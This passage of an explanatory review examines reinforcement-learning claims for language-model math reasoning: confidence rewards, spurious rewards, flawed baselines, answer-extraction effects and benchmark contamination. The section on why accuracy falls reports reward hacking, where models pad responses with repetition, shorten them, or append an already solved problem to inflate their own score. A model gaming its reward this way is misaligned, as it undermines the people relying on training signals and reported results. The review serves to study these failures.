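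| OLMo 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 30.2% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

Arbitrary rewards alone don't explain these gains. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards in the same set-up, its performance got much worse. The OLMo result is also notable because Shao and colleagues' spurious rewards hardly changed OLMo models.

Zhao and colleagues also report that training on mathematics with self-certainty carries over better to programming than training with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with self-certainty but fell to 8.5% with correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B did not show this advantage, scoring 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with correct answers.

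Confidence may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training than as a replacement for it. One pass through the data with self-certainty followed by one with correct answers brought Qwen2.5-3B to 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct answers. The difference is only 14 problems, but it fits Gao and colleagues' finding about the order of training.

### What improves first

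Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers separately from correctly formatted ones as they trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH. The table gives the counts for MATH-500.

| Training step | Correct answer, correct format | Correct answer, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps the model's score rose by 28 problems, entirely because of formatting, while the number of correct answers it found fell by two. By step 40 it had become worse at mathematics. The paper reports 235 correct answers at that step instead of 261, apparently because the totals for right and wrong answers were swapped, so the decline was smaller than its text suggests.

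Learning to stop also helped. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct value of a product of sines, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens. It then began checking the result by other methods and reached the 3,072-token limit before boxing an answer. After 40 steps with the token-level entropy reward, it gave a short solution to the same problem and boxed the answer. This is an improvement under a length limit, but the model could already do the mathematics.

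*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) describes a similar effect, using negative token-level entropy as the reward. It reports gains across several model families on tests from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science. The largest gains were in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which started at or near zero because they often failed to follow the instructions. Confidence matched accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response, so a model's certainty at the end of a solution may be more informative than its certainty at the start.

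### Why accuracy falls again

The next table follows Zhang and colleagues' models for 80 steps on MATH-500.

| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token-level entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
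| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | Self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Some runs are exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that performance eventually falls below its starting level. Qwen3-1.7B was still 11.5 points above its starting level after 80 steps with the entropy reward, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving with self-certainty. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second result to that model's extensive training in mathematics.

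They attribute the declines to a model moving from too little confidence to too much. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" tend to appear where a model is uncertain, so lowering entropy makes them rarer. In one problem, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept writing doubts about it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it gave the right answer. After 80 steps, it added up the terms incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking. The example illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model can make an arithmetic mistake for many reasons.

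The rewards also allow shortcuts, which depend on how each reward treats length. If a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.6, adding 100 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition halves the average to 0.3 without improving the solution. A reward based on the probability of the whole response favors short responses instead. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a 20-token response has a total probability of about 0.12 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these rewards, average entropy led to repetitive responses and total probability led to overly short ones. Training on self-certainty led to a slower decline, but nearly every setting they tried eventually reduced accuracy.

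Zhao and colleagues found another shortcut when they had the untrained model score responses throughout training. After about 100 steps, the model being trained had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its response, and accuracy then collapsed. By contrast, training on majority votes was more stable when the labels kept coming from the untrained model, because adding text to a response doesn't make its answer match a fixed label.

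Updating the scorer along with the model avoided this shortcut, and Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B then stayed near its peak through two passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, problems and reward, but accuracy fell below its starting level by step 60. Neither paper resolves this difference, and the method seems sensitive to its settings. Zhao and colleagues' recipe initially failed on Qwen2.5-7B, which solved the given problem and then started an unrelated one. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses per problem to make it work.

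### Instruction-tuned models

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B declined from the start, which suggests that training for confidence helps less when a model already follows instructions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model started with an entropy of at least 0.49 and improved clearly with self-certainty training. The mixture with 20% started at 0.44 and barely improved, like the fully instruction-tuned model, which started at 0.38.

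Zhang et al. conclude that high initial entropy is what allows a model to improve. But the instruction-tuned model probably already formats a larger share of its answers correctly, which leaves less for the training to fix. He et al. doubt that entropy is the deciding factor, because base models in their majority-vote experiments started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner.

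Instruction-tuned models can still gain. Gao and colleagues' one-problem method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 43.1% to 44.5%, and Prabhudesai and colleagues report larger gains for other instruction-tuned models. He and colleagues class Prabhudesai and colleagues' work as test-time training, like TTRL, where small problem sets make collapse less likely.

A model may also need to follow the chat format before it can learn. Zhao and colleagues could not raise the near-zero accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, probably because it couldn't handle the chat template and its confidence therefore had little to do with mathematics.

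### When confidence points to the wrong answer

To see whether this training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems with the sequence-level entropy reward. After 100 passes, the greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer, right or wrong.

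Training on a mistake can still help a model solve other problems. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems for which its most confident responses were mostly wrong, and it began to solve two others. These were the same two problems it had learned to solve in the earlier experiment, so the result shows that the effect can spread between problems, but not how often it does.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) studies why such training becomes unstable by examining how the problems in a training set influence one another. It finds that collapse grows with the size of the set and the model's initial entropy. Correcting an imbalance in the model's answers did not preserve accuracy, because the instability moved to another pattern that the problems shared. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) tries to prolong the gains by comparing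 responses at several levels of certainty and using only some of the resulting signals. It reports better results than earlier confidence methods, but the rewards still come entirely from the model's own probabilities, so the method can reward a consistently confident mistake.

A model can sometimes learn more from checking its work than from becoming more confident. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt, and that judgement became the reward. This reward made both Qwen3 base models they trained (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) more accurate than an entropy reward did. The judgements became less reliable around step 200 as the model learned to exploit them, but then recovered. The smaller model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned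 version succeeded with both.

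## How much of the gain comes from an underestimated starting score?

Every gain reported so far is the difference between a model's scores before and after training, so it can be large because the final score is high or because the starting score is too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the starting score was often too low. Researchers raised the untrained model's accuracy from about 50% to about 70% by changing only the prompt, and training with coin-flip rewards raised it to roughly the same level. An underestimated starting score can therefore account for most of the gain from uninformative rewards on this test, but only part of the gain from informative ones.

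### How a capable model gets a low score

A benchmark score counts the responses in which a program finds the right answer, so a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability. A base model may have seen little text in the researchers' chat template, and may continue the prompt instead of answering the question. As in the experiments described earlier, it may also leave a right answer outside the box or reach the length limit before giving one. A strict program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

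These losses multiply. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the right answer on 75% of problems, but it finishes only 85% of its responses and puts the answer in the box in 90% of those. If the three are independent, its score is 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 57%. If training raises the rates of finishing and boxing to 99% each, the score rises to about 74% with no improvement in reasoning.

### The same model with different prompts

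In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the Qwen2.5-Math base models with four prompts, without further training. One prompt was the template from *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average accuracy across five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
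|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| The question alone | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

The 7B model solves anywhere from none to more than two thirds of the MATH-500 problems, depending on the prompt. Both models do best when the prompt contains only the question. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pretrained them on text in which answers directly follow questions, so even without a template they already behave somewhat like instruction-tuned models. The Llama and DeepSeek models in the same study were more likely to answer a question when it was placed in a suitable template.

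Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on MATH-500. Removing the chat template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 50.6% to 72.2% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's from 40.0% to 67.6%. For the instruction-tuned versions of these models, which had learned the template, removing it changed the score by at most 1.4 points. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned Qwen models barely improved with any reward, since the template had little effect on their starting scores.

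Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiments with spurious rewards. The accuracy of the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely converged to the untrained model's accuracy without the template. They conclude that most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. The matching scores support this conclusion but don't prove it, because two models with the same score may still solve different problems in different ways. Separately, Wu and colleagues believe that the untrained model scores so well because it memorised many of the test problems.

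Even a prompt with no useful content can raise a model's score almost as much as training with coin-flip rewards. In a blog post, the Spurious Rewards team (Shao and colleagues) added meaningless placeholder text to the test questions. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt, and higher than with any of the established prompts they tried. The team also reports that spurious rewards produce gains with several different prompts, not only the default one.

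### Comparing published starting scores

In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on training with one example and three papers on confidence rewards. They compared each paper's starting scores with Alibaba's official figures or with the standardized measurements in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers reported starting scores much lower than these reference scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly.

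Chandak and colleagues attribute the low scores to ordinary evaluation choices, such as the prompt format, the sampling temperature, the length limit and how a program extracts answers. Some of the official figures come from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models were tested without any. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method that improves reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few examples in the prompt do.

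The table below makes the same kind of comparison for experiments described earlier. The standardized starting scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The scores without a template come from Wu and colleagues for the 7B models and from Liu and colleagues for the 1.5B model. The last column is the score after training minus the score without a template.

| Experiment on MATH-500 | Start in the paper | After training | Standardized start | Start without template | Gain over the last |
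|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% | 72.2% | −1.4 |
| Wrong labels, same model (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% | 73.5% | 64.3% | 72.2% | +1.3 |
| Ground truth, same model (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 72.2% | +6.3 |
| Majority vote, same model (Zuo and colleagues) | 46.7% | 83.4% | 64.3% | 72.2% | +11.2 |
| Entropy loss, same model (Gao and colleagues) | 53.0% | 78.8% | 64.3% | 72.2% | +6.6 |
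| One problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Wang and colleagues) | 36.0% | 72.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% | +11.0 |
| One problem, Qwen2.5-7B (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | 40.8% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 67.6% | −2.4 |
| Self-certainty, Qwen2.5-7B (Zhao and colleagues) | 63.6% | 75.0% | 64.6% | 67.6% | +7.4 |

Every gain shrinks, and those from coin flips and wrong labels nearly disappear. Most methods that use some information about the right answer, even the model's own vote, keep a gain of 6 to 11 points. These figures are approximate because the groups used different length limits and sampling settings. Zuo and colleagues also trained on the test questions, and Gao and colleagues reported a favourable run.

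### Would a better evaluation help the trained models too?

One reader of the essay objected that it had corrected the untrained models' scores but not the trained models' scores. A better evaluation might add 15 points to both and leave the gain unchanged. The reader also found the 49% starting score in *Spurious Rewards* plausible, because the Qwen2.5-Math report gives 55.4% with four worked examples. The essayists replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test set, not MATH-500, and that other groups had also measured a starting score of about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that someone should evaluate both models in the same way, but said that the papers had not released their trained models. Their main point was that if better settings alone can raise accuracy, a similar rise after training doesn't show better reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence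 for their claims, not that the claims were false.

Other experiments suggest that the correction differs between the two models. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1's template, with Qwen's template and with no template. With a suitable set of training problems, all three runs ended at an average of about 40% on the five tests. The starting averages were 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1%, so the gain was about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending only on the template. They say that unsuitable templates destroy an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

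Results with different training problems also suggest that part of the gain comes from an underestimated starting score. With Qwen's template, training on 8,000 grade-school word problems nearly doubled the 1.5B model's accuracy on the much harder tests. Such simple problems are unlikely to have taught it competition mathematics. With DeepSeek-R1's template, which suits the model less well, a narrow set of problems led to a lower final score, so the model had more to learn from the training.

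Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same evaluation method for base models, publicly released models that other groups had trained from those base models with reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with a range where they tested several trained models.

| Base model | Untrained | After reinforcement learning | Instruction-tuned version |
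|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 76.5–79.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 77.9–83.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3% | 12.0% | 57.5% |

The first three models still gain at least 12 points under a common evaluation, so an underestimated starting score does not explain all of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. None of these models was trained on spurious rewards, however, so the results do not test whether an underestimated starting score explains the gains from those rewards. The common evaluation also did not show the untrained models at their best, since the Qwen2.5-Math models score 8 to 10 points higher without a template.

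The last row shows that a standard evaluation can also be unsuitable. Zhao and colleagues measured the same Qwen2.5-1.5B at 9.0% before training and more than 50% afterwards. The 12.0% in the table may therefore understate how much reinforcement learning improved this model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found far less improvement in models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. For one such series, Open-RS, the developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests after further reinforcement learning. Under the common evaluation, these models were not significantly better than the model they started from.

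### Where the program looks for the answer

The program that extracts answers can create an apparent gain even when researchers give the base and trained models the same prompt. Lyu (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Same Answer, New Box*. In one example, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct.

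Lyu generated responses from base models and their trained versions, then scored the same responses twice. The first score came from extraction programs copied from public code. The second came from a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. If the first method finds a gain of g₁ and the second a gain of g₂, the share of the gain due to format is

$$\text{format share}=\frac{g_1-g_2}{g_1}$$

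On 500 multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points when scored by a program that reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points when scored by Lyu's program. The 20.8-point difference, 68% of the larger gain, is due to format.

Over 46 such comparisons, the average gain fell from 22.5 to 4.0 points, a format share of 82%. The comparisons cover four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, all from the SimpleRL family and trained on mathematics with correct answers, and the tests were multiple-choice questions on other subjects. The result therefore concerns claims that training on mathematics also improves performance on other subjects. It doesn't mean that 82% of the gain on MATH-500 is format. On MATH-500 and a set of grade-school problems, 96% to 97% of the responses with a readable answer had a box before and after training, and the programs that read only boxes showed almost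 no format gain.

The 82% is also not a correction to any published score, because Lyu chose the prompts and paired extraction programs with tests they weren't designed for. The share changes little under most other choices. It was 77% when language models read the responses in place of Lyu's program, and 79% when the prompt itself asked for a box. But it was only 56% with one program that also looks for letters in the text, and in a pilot experiment a different prompt lowered it from about 87% to 31% for one model on one test. The share was just 2% for a model with 32 billion parameters that was trained by a different method and whose base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

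Scoring the same responses with different programs can change whether a model appears to have improved. On the 500 science questions, the reported change ranged from a gain of 30.6 points to a loss of 1.8, depending on the program.

### How much could be chance?

If a model answers a share p of n problems correctly, and each problem counts as an independent trial, the standard error of its score is

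$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 30 AIME problems at 15% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/30), or about 6.5 percentage points, which is about two problems. Two standard errors either side of 15% gives a range of 2% to 28%. For 500 problems at 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points.

Chance could easily explain the 1.4-point difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B after coin-flip training and the untrained model without a template. The 6.3-point gain that remains for ground-truth training is about 2.3 times the standard error of a difference between two such scores, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

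Averaging several attempts per problem removes only part of the error. If a model has a 15% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, ten attempts at each reduce the standard error from 6.5 points to 2.1. If it always solves the same few problems and never the others, more attempts don't reduce the error, because the remaining uncertainty is about which problems are on the test. Real models fall between these two cases.

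Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the variation by testing nine models with 20 random seeds each. A single model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on a 40-problem version of AMC. Changing the sampling temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on a different computer cluster changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. A gain of a few points on AIME is therefore weak evidence of improvement if the starting and final scores come from different papers.

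### What a claim of improvement needs

These results suggest several checks before anyone credits a new reward with better reasoning.

- **The best untrained prompt.** Researchers should test the untrained model with several prompts, including the question alone and a few worked examples, and compare the trained model with the highest score. Both models need the same length limit, and one long enough to finish their answers.
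- **A second way of reading the answers.** Scoring the saved responses again with a more lenient program requires no further training. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish these responses along with the trained models, so that others can do the same.
- **Several seeds.** Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small tests such as AIME, with the standard deviation reported. Repeating the training matters too, since Gao and colleagues' results varied by a factor of two between training seeds.
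- **Several model families.** As Shao and colleagues recommend, researchers should test models from outside the Qwen series. A method that also works on Llama or OLMo models is less likely to depend on one family's response to a template.
- **A run with a spurious reward.** A coin-flip run with otherwise identical settings shows how much a model improves without any information about the answers. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, ground truth added 7.7 points more than coin flips did. This is close to the 6.3 points by which the same trained model beats the untrained one without a template.

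## Had the models already seen the test problems?

Without any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves about 72% of MATH-500 when the prompt contains only the question. It may be good at mathematics, or it may remember the problems. The collection behind MATH-500 has been public since 2021, and some websites post the problems with full solutions. Wu and colleagues argue that random and wrong rewards seem to work mainly because of contamination, meaning that the model's training data included test problems. On this view, reinforcement learning helps the model retrieve answers it has already stored. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 models had seen many of the problems, but the evidence that memory produces the gains is weaker, partly because the uncontaminated test that Wu and colleagues built differs from MATH-500 in several other ways.

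### Completing a problem from its opening words

Outsiders can't search Alibaba's training data, so Wu and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in the models' behavior. They gave each model only the first part of a problem and let it continue. The completion rate is the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduces exactly. Partial-prompt accuracy is the share for which its continuation contains the correct answer.

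One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors. 2²⁴ can't be inferred from the opening words, so Qwen2.5-7B must have seen the problem or a copy of it.

The table gives results for the first 60% of each problem, with one attempt per problem and no chat template. The LiveMathBench version used has 100 problems and dates from May 2025, after these models were released.

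| Test | Text completed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Text completed, Llama 3.1 8B | Answered from 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answered from the full text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

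The completion rates are hard to explain without contamination. Given only 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems. It completed none of the LiveMathBench or AIME 2025 problems, so predictable endings can't account for its results on MATH-500. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of the text, less than the mathematics model but far more than Llama.

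Newer Qwen models show the same pattern, and the larger ones have memorized more. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed the text of 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the problems. The versions with further training completed 5% to 7%. They may still have memorized the problems, since further training teaches a model to respond to a text instead of continuing it.

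Partial-prompt accuracy is less reliable evidence. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems from partial text, compared with Qwen's 53.6%, but it also answered only 1.6% from the full text, so it was failing for reasons unrelated to memory. When the instruction-tuned versions were given only the first 60% of the text, Llama fell from 43.6% to 15.0% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 83.6% to 31.8%, so both kept a little over a third of their full-text accuracy. A model can evidently get some answers right from an incomplete problem by guessing or by filling in a plausible ending.

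The audit covers the test problems. It doesn't check whether a model has already seen the problems used for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues believe their training problems were new to Qwen2.5-Math because its listed sources don't include those datasets.

### Remembering the problem or the answer

A model that can reproduce a problem hasn't necessarily memorized the answer. It can fill in the missing text and then try to solve the problem like any other. One MATH-500 problem is to count the divisors of a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab, where a and b are different primes greater than 2. Given the first 40% of the question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest, simplified the expression to 2ab and correctly counted eight divisors. These steps are valid algebra, so the model may have worked out the answer rather than recalled it.

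Another of Wu and colleagues' examples points more clearly to a remembered answer. An AIME 2024 problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers add up to 300 and also satisfy a more complicated equation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the question, proposed a program to search through the possible values, and gave the program's output as 601, the correct answer. There are 45,451 triples that add up to 300, and the model couldn't run the program. Since it showed no other working that would lead to 601, it had probably seen the answer.

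AIME scores also suggest that memorization affects results on the test as a whole. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18.3% of the AIME 2024 problems when given their full text and 14.2% when given only the first 40% of it, averaged over 16 attempts. For AIME 2025, the figures were 6.9% and zero. The 16.7% in the table is less reliable because it comes from a single attempt at 30 problems. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, spurious rewards also raised scores much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. Contamination would explain both differences between the two years, although the problems may also differ in difficulty.

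### Training on fresh arithmetic

To test whether spurious rewards work on problems that a model cannot have memorised, Wu and colleagues created RandomCalculation, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. The generator starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins shorter expressions into longer ones with randomly chosen operations. For example, it can build a five-step expression by joining a three-step expression to a one-step expression, with the operation between them as the fifth step. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

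$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

and its answer is 8586.00036544592.

A model would rarely produce all these digits, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would give it almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead. If the model answers a and the correct answer is b, the reward is

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

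where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first deduction depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the size of the answer. In the problem above, an answer of 8500 has an absolute error of about 86, so it loses the full 0.5 for the first part. Its relative error is only 1%, which costs another 0.005 and leaves a reward of 0.495. An answer of 8586 earns about 0.9998, although a model could reach it by ignoring the whole middle term.

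Wu and colleagues ran separate experiments on the five-step and ten-step problems, each with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually earned a higher reward than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts at each problem, which Wu and colleagues treat as its ceiling. More attempts would have raised that ceiling, but the result suggests that training did more than make the model's good answers more frequent.

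Random rewards and wrong labels led to unstable training. On five-step problems the model stayed near its starting level or gained slightly, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better formatting. On ten-step problems these gains mostly disappeared. Inverted rewards, which favor worse answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance, as expected from their negative J. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B didn't exceed its own best-of-16 score even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards took it below its starting score.

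### How arithmetic differs from MATH-500

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for the gains on MATH-500. Qwen may have memorized the problems, or it may be so strong at mathematics that even noisy training helps it. They argue that if strength were the explanation, spurious rewards should also work on uncontaminated problems. Spurious rewards don't work on those problems, so the researchers conclude that contamination is responsible for the gains.

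This conclusion doesn't follow, because the two tests differ in the skills they require as well as in contamination. A MATH-500 problem usually requires the model to find a method, and a useful habit such as code reasoning can help it do so. In RandomCalculation the method is obvious, and the hard part is doing a long calculation accurately. Writing the expression in Python doesn't make that easier, because the model still has to predict the output without running the program. Shao and colleagues' explanation, that spurious rewards strengthen useful habits, therefore also predicts little or no gain on this test, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

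The training also differed. For MATH-500, Wu and colleagues followed Shao and colleagues' set-up, training the model on one collection of problems and testing it on another. For RandomCalculation, they trained it on the same kind of problem used in validation, with a graded reward. A closer comparison would replace MATH-500 with new competition problems of similar difficulty and leave everything else unchanged.

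Wu and colleagues also measured how much the models' responses before and after training overlapped. They used ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only about 0.25 on either arithmetic set. They take the higher overlap as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised solutions. But correct rewards produced nearly the same contrast, 0.56 on MATH-500 and about 0.2 on arithmetic, so most of the difference comes from the tests and their training set-ups.

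Finally, Wu and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the digits of its final answers on 100 problems from each test. On MATH-500, these probabilities were high both before and after training with random rewards. On ten-step arithmetic, they varied more, and 0.5 was a typical value. Wu and colleagues argue that the clipping rule makes likely tokens even more likely, so random rewards would reinforce memorised answers and leave the arithmetic almost unchanged.

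But a model can be confident in an answer without having memorized it. By the time it states the answer, it has usually written out most of the solution. If the last line of working is −1 + 5, the model will be nearly certain of 4 whether or not it has seen the problem before. It can be less certain of a long decimal because it may be unsure of any of the digits.

### Looking for memory inside the network

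Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers in the model's internal workings. They asked why a model that had already stored the answers would score so poorly before training. One possible reason is the chat template. In Wu and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, and it answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without the template but only 20.2% with it. If the template makes stored answers harder to reach, training with the template could make them accessible again.

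Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens that follows a prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the answer's t-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Perplexity falls as a model gives the tokens in a text higher probabilities. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. At 0.9 each, it is about 1.11. During 150 steps of training with wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity for the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity for the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

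Yan and colleagues interpret this divergence as a sign that the model formed a shortcut from the problem to a memorised answer, at the expense of its general command of language. The formula includes no working between the prompt and the answer, so a fall suggests a more direct link between them. But the model also solved more MATH-500 problems after training, so correct answers would be expected to become somewhat more probable even without such a shortcut. LiveMathBench is much harder for this model, which could explain why the correct answers to its problems remained improbable.

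### The layers involved

Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes each token through 28 layers. Each layer contains an attention component, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which researchers often regard as a store of facts. To find out which layers mattered, Yan and colleagues ran the untrained model, replaced the internal signals at one layer with those from a model trained on spurious rewards, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Replacing the MLP signals restored more accuracy than replacing the attention signals, and the effect remained strong up to layer 20 before dropping sharply at layer 21.

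Yan and colleagues compared internal signals for problems they considered memorised with those for other problems. The signals diverged most at layers 18 to 20, and a simple classifier separated the two groups best at layer 20. From these and other measurements, they conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal.

When Yan and colleagues exchanged signals between the trained and untrained versions of Llama and OLMo, they found no comparable pattern. They take this as confirmation that the pattern depends on contamination. But spurious rewards hardly improved those models, so there was little accuracy to restore. Qwen3-8B is a more useful comparison because it shows signs of contamination and did improve. It matched Qwen2.5-Math-7B in some measurements but resembled Llama and OLMo in the exchange.

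Next, Yan and colleagues reset the MLPs in selected layers of the trained model to their original weights. The table gives accuracy on problems they classed as memorised.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math. Accuracy on problems the model had solved both before and after training barely changed. These layers therefore contribute to the gain but can't produce it alone. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on the Minerva Math problems was 46%, slightly below that of the untrained model.

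### Turning the effect up and down

Yan and colleagues also changed the model's behavior without retraining it, by scaling the activity of ten MLP neurons in a given layer as the model wrote. At layer 18, increasing the activity raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4 points, and reducing it lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The same procedure had no consistent effect on the clean test.

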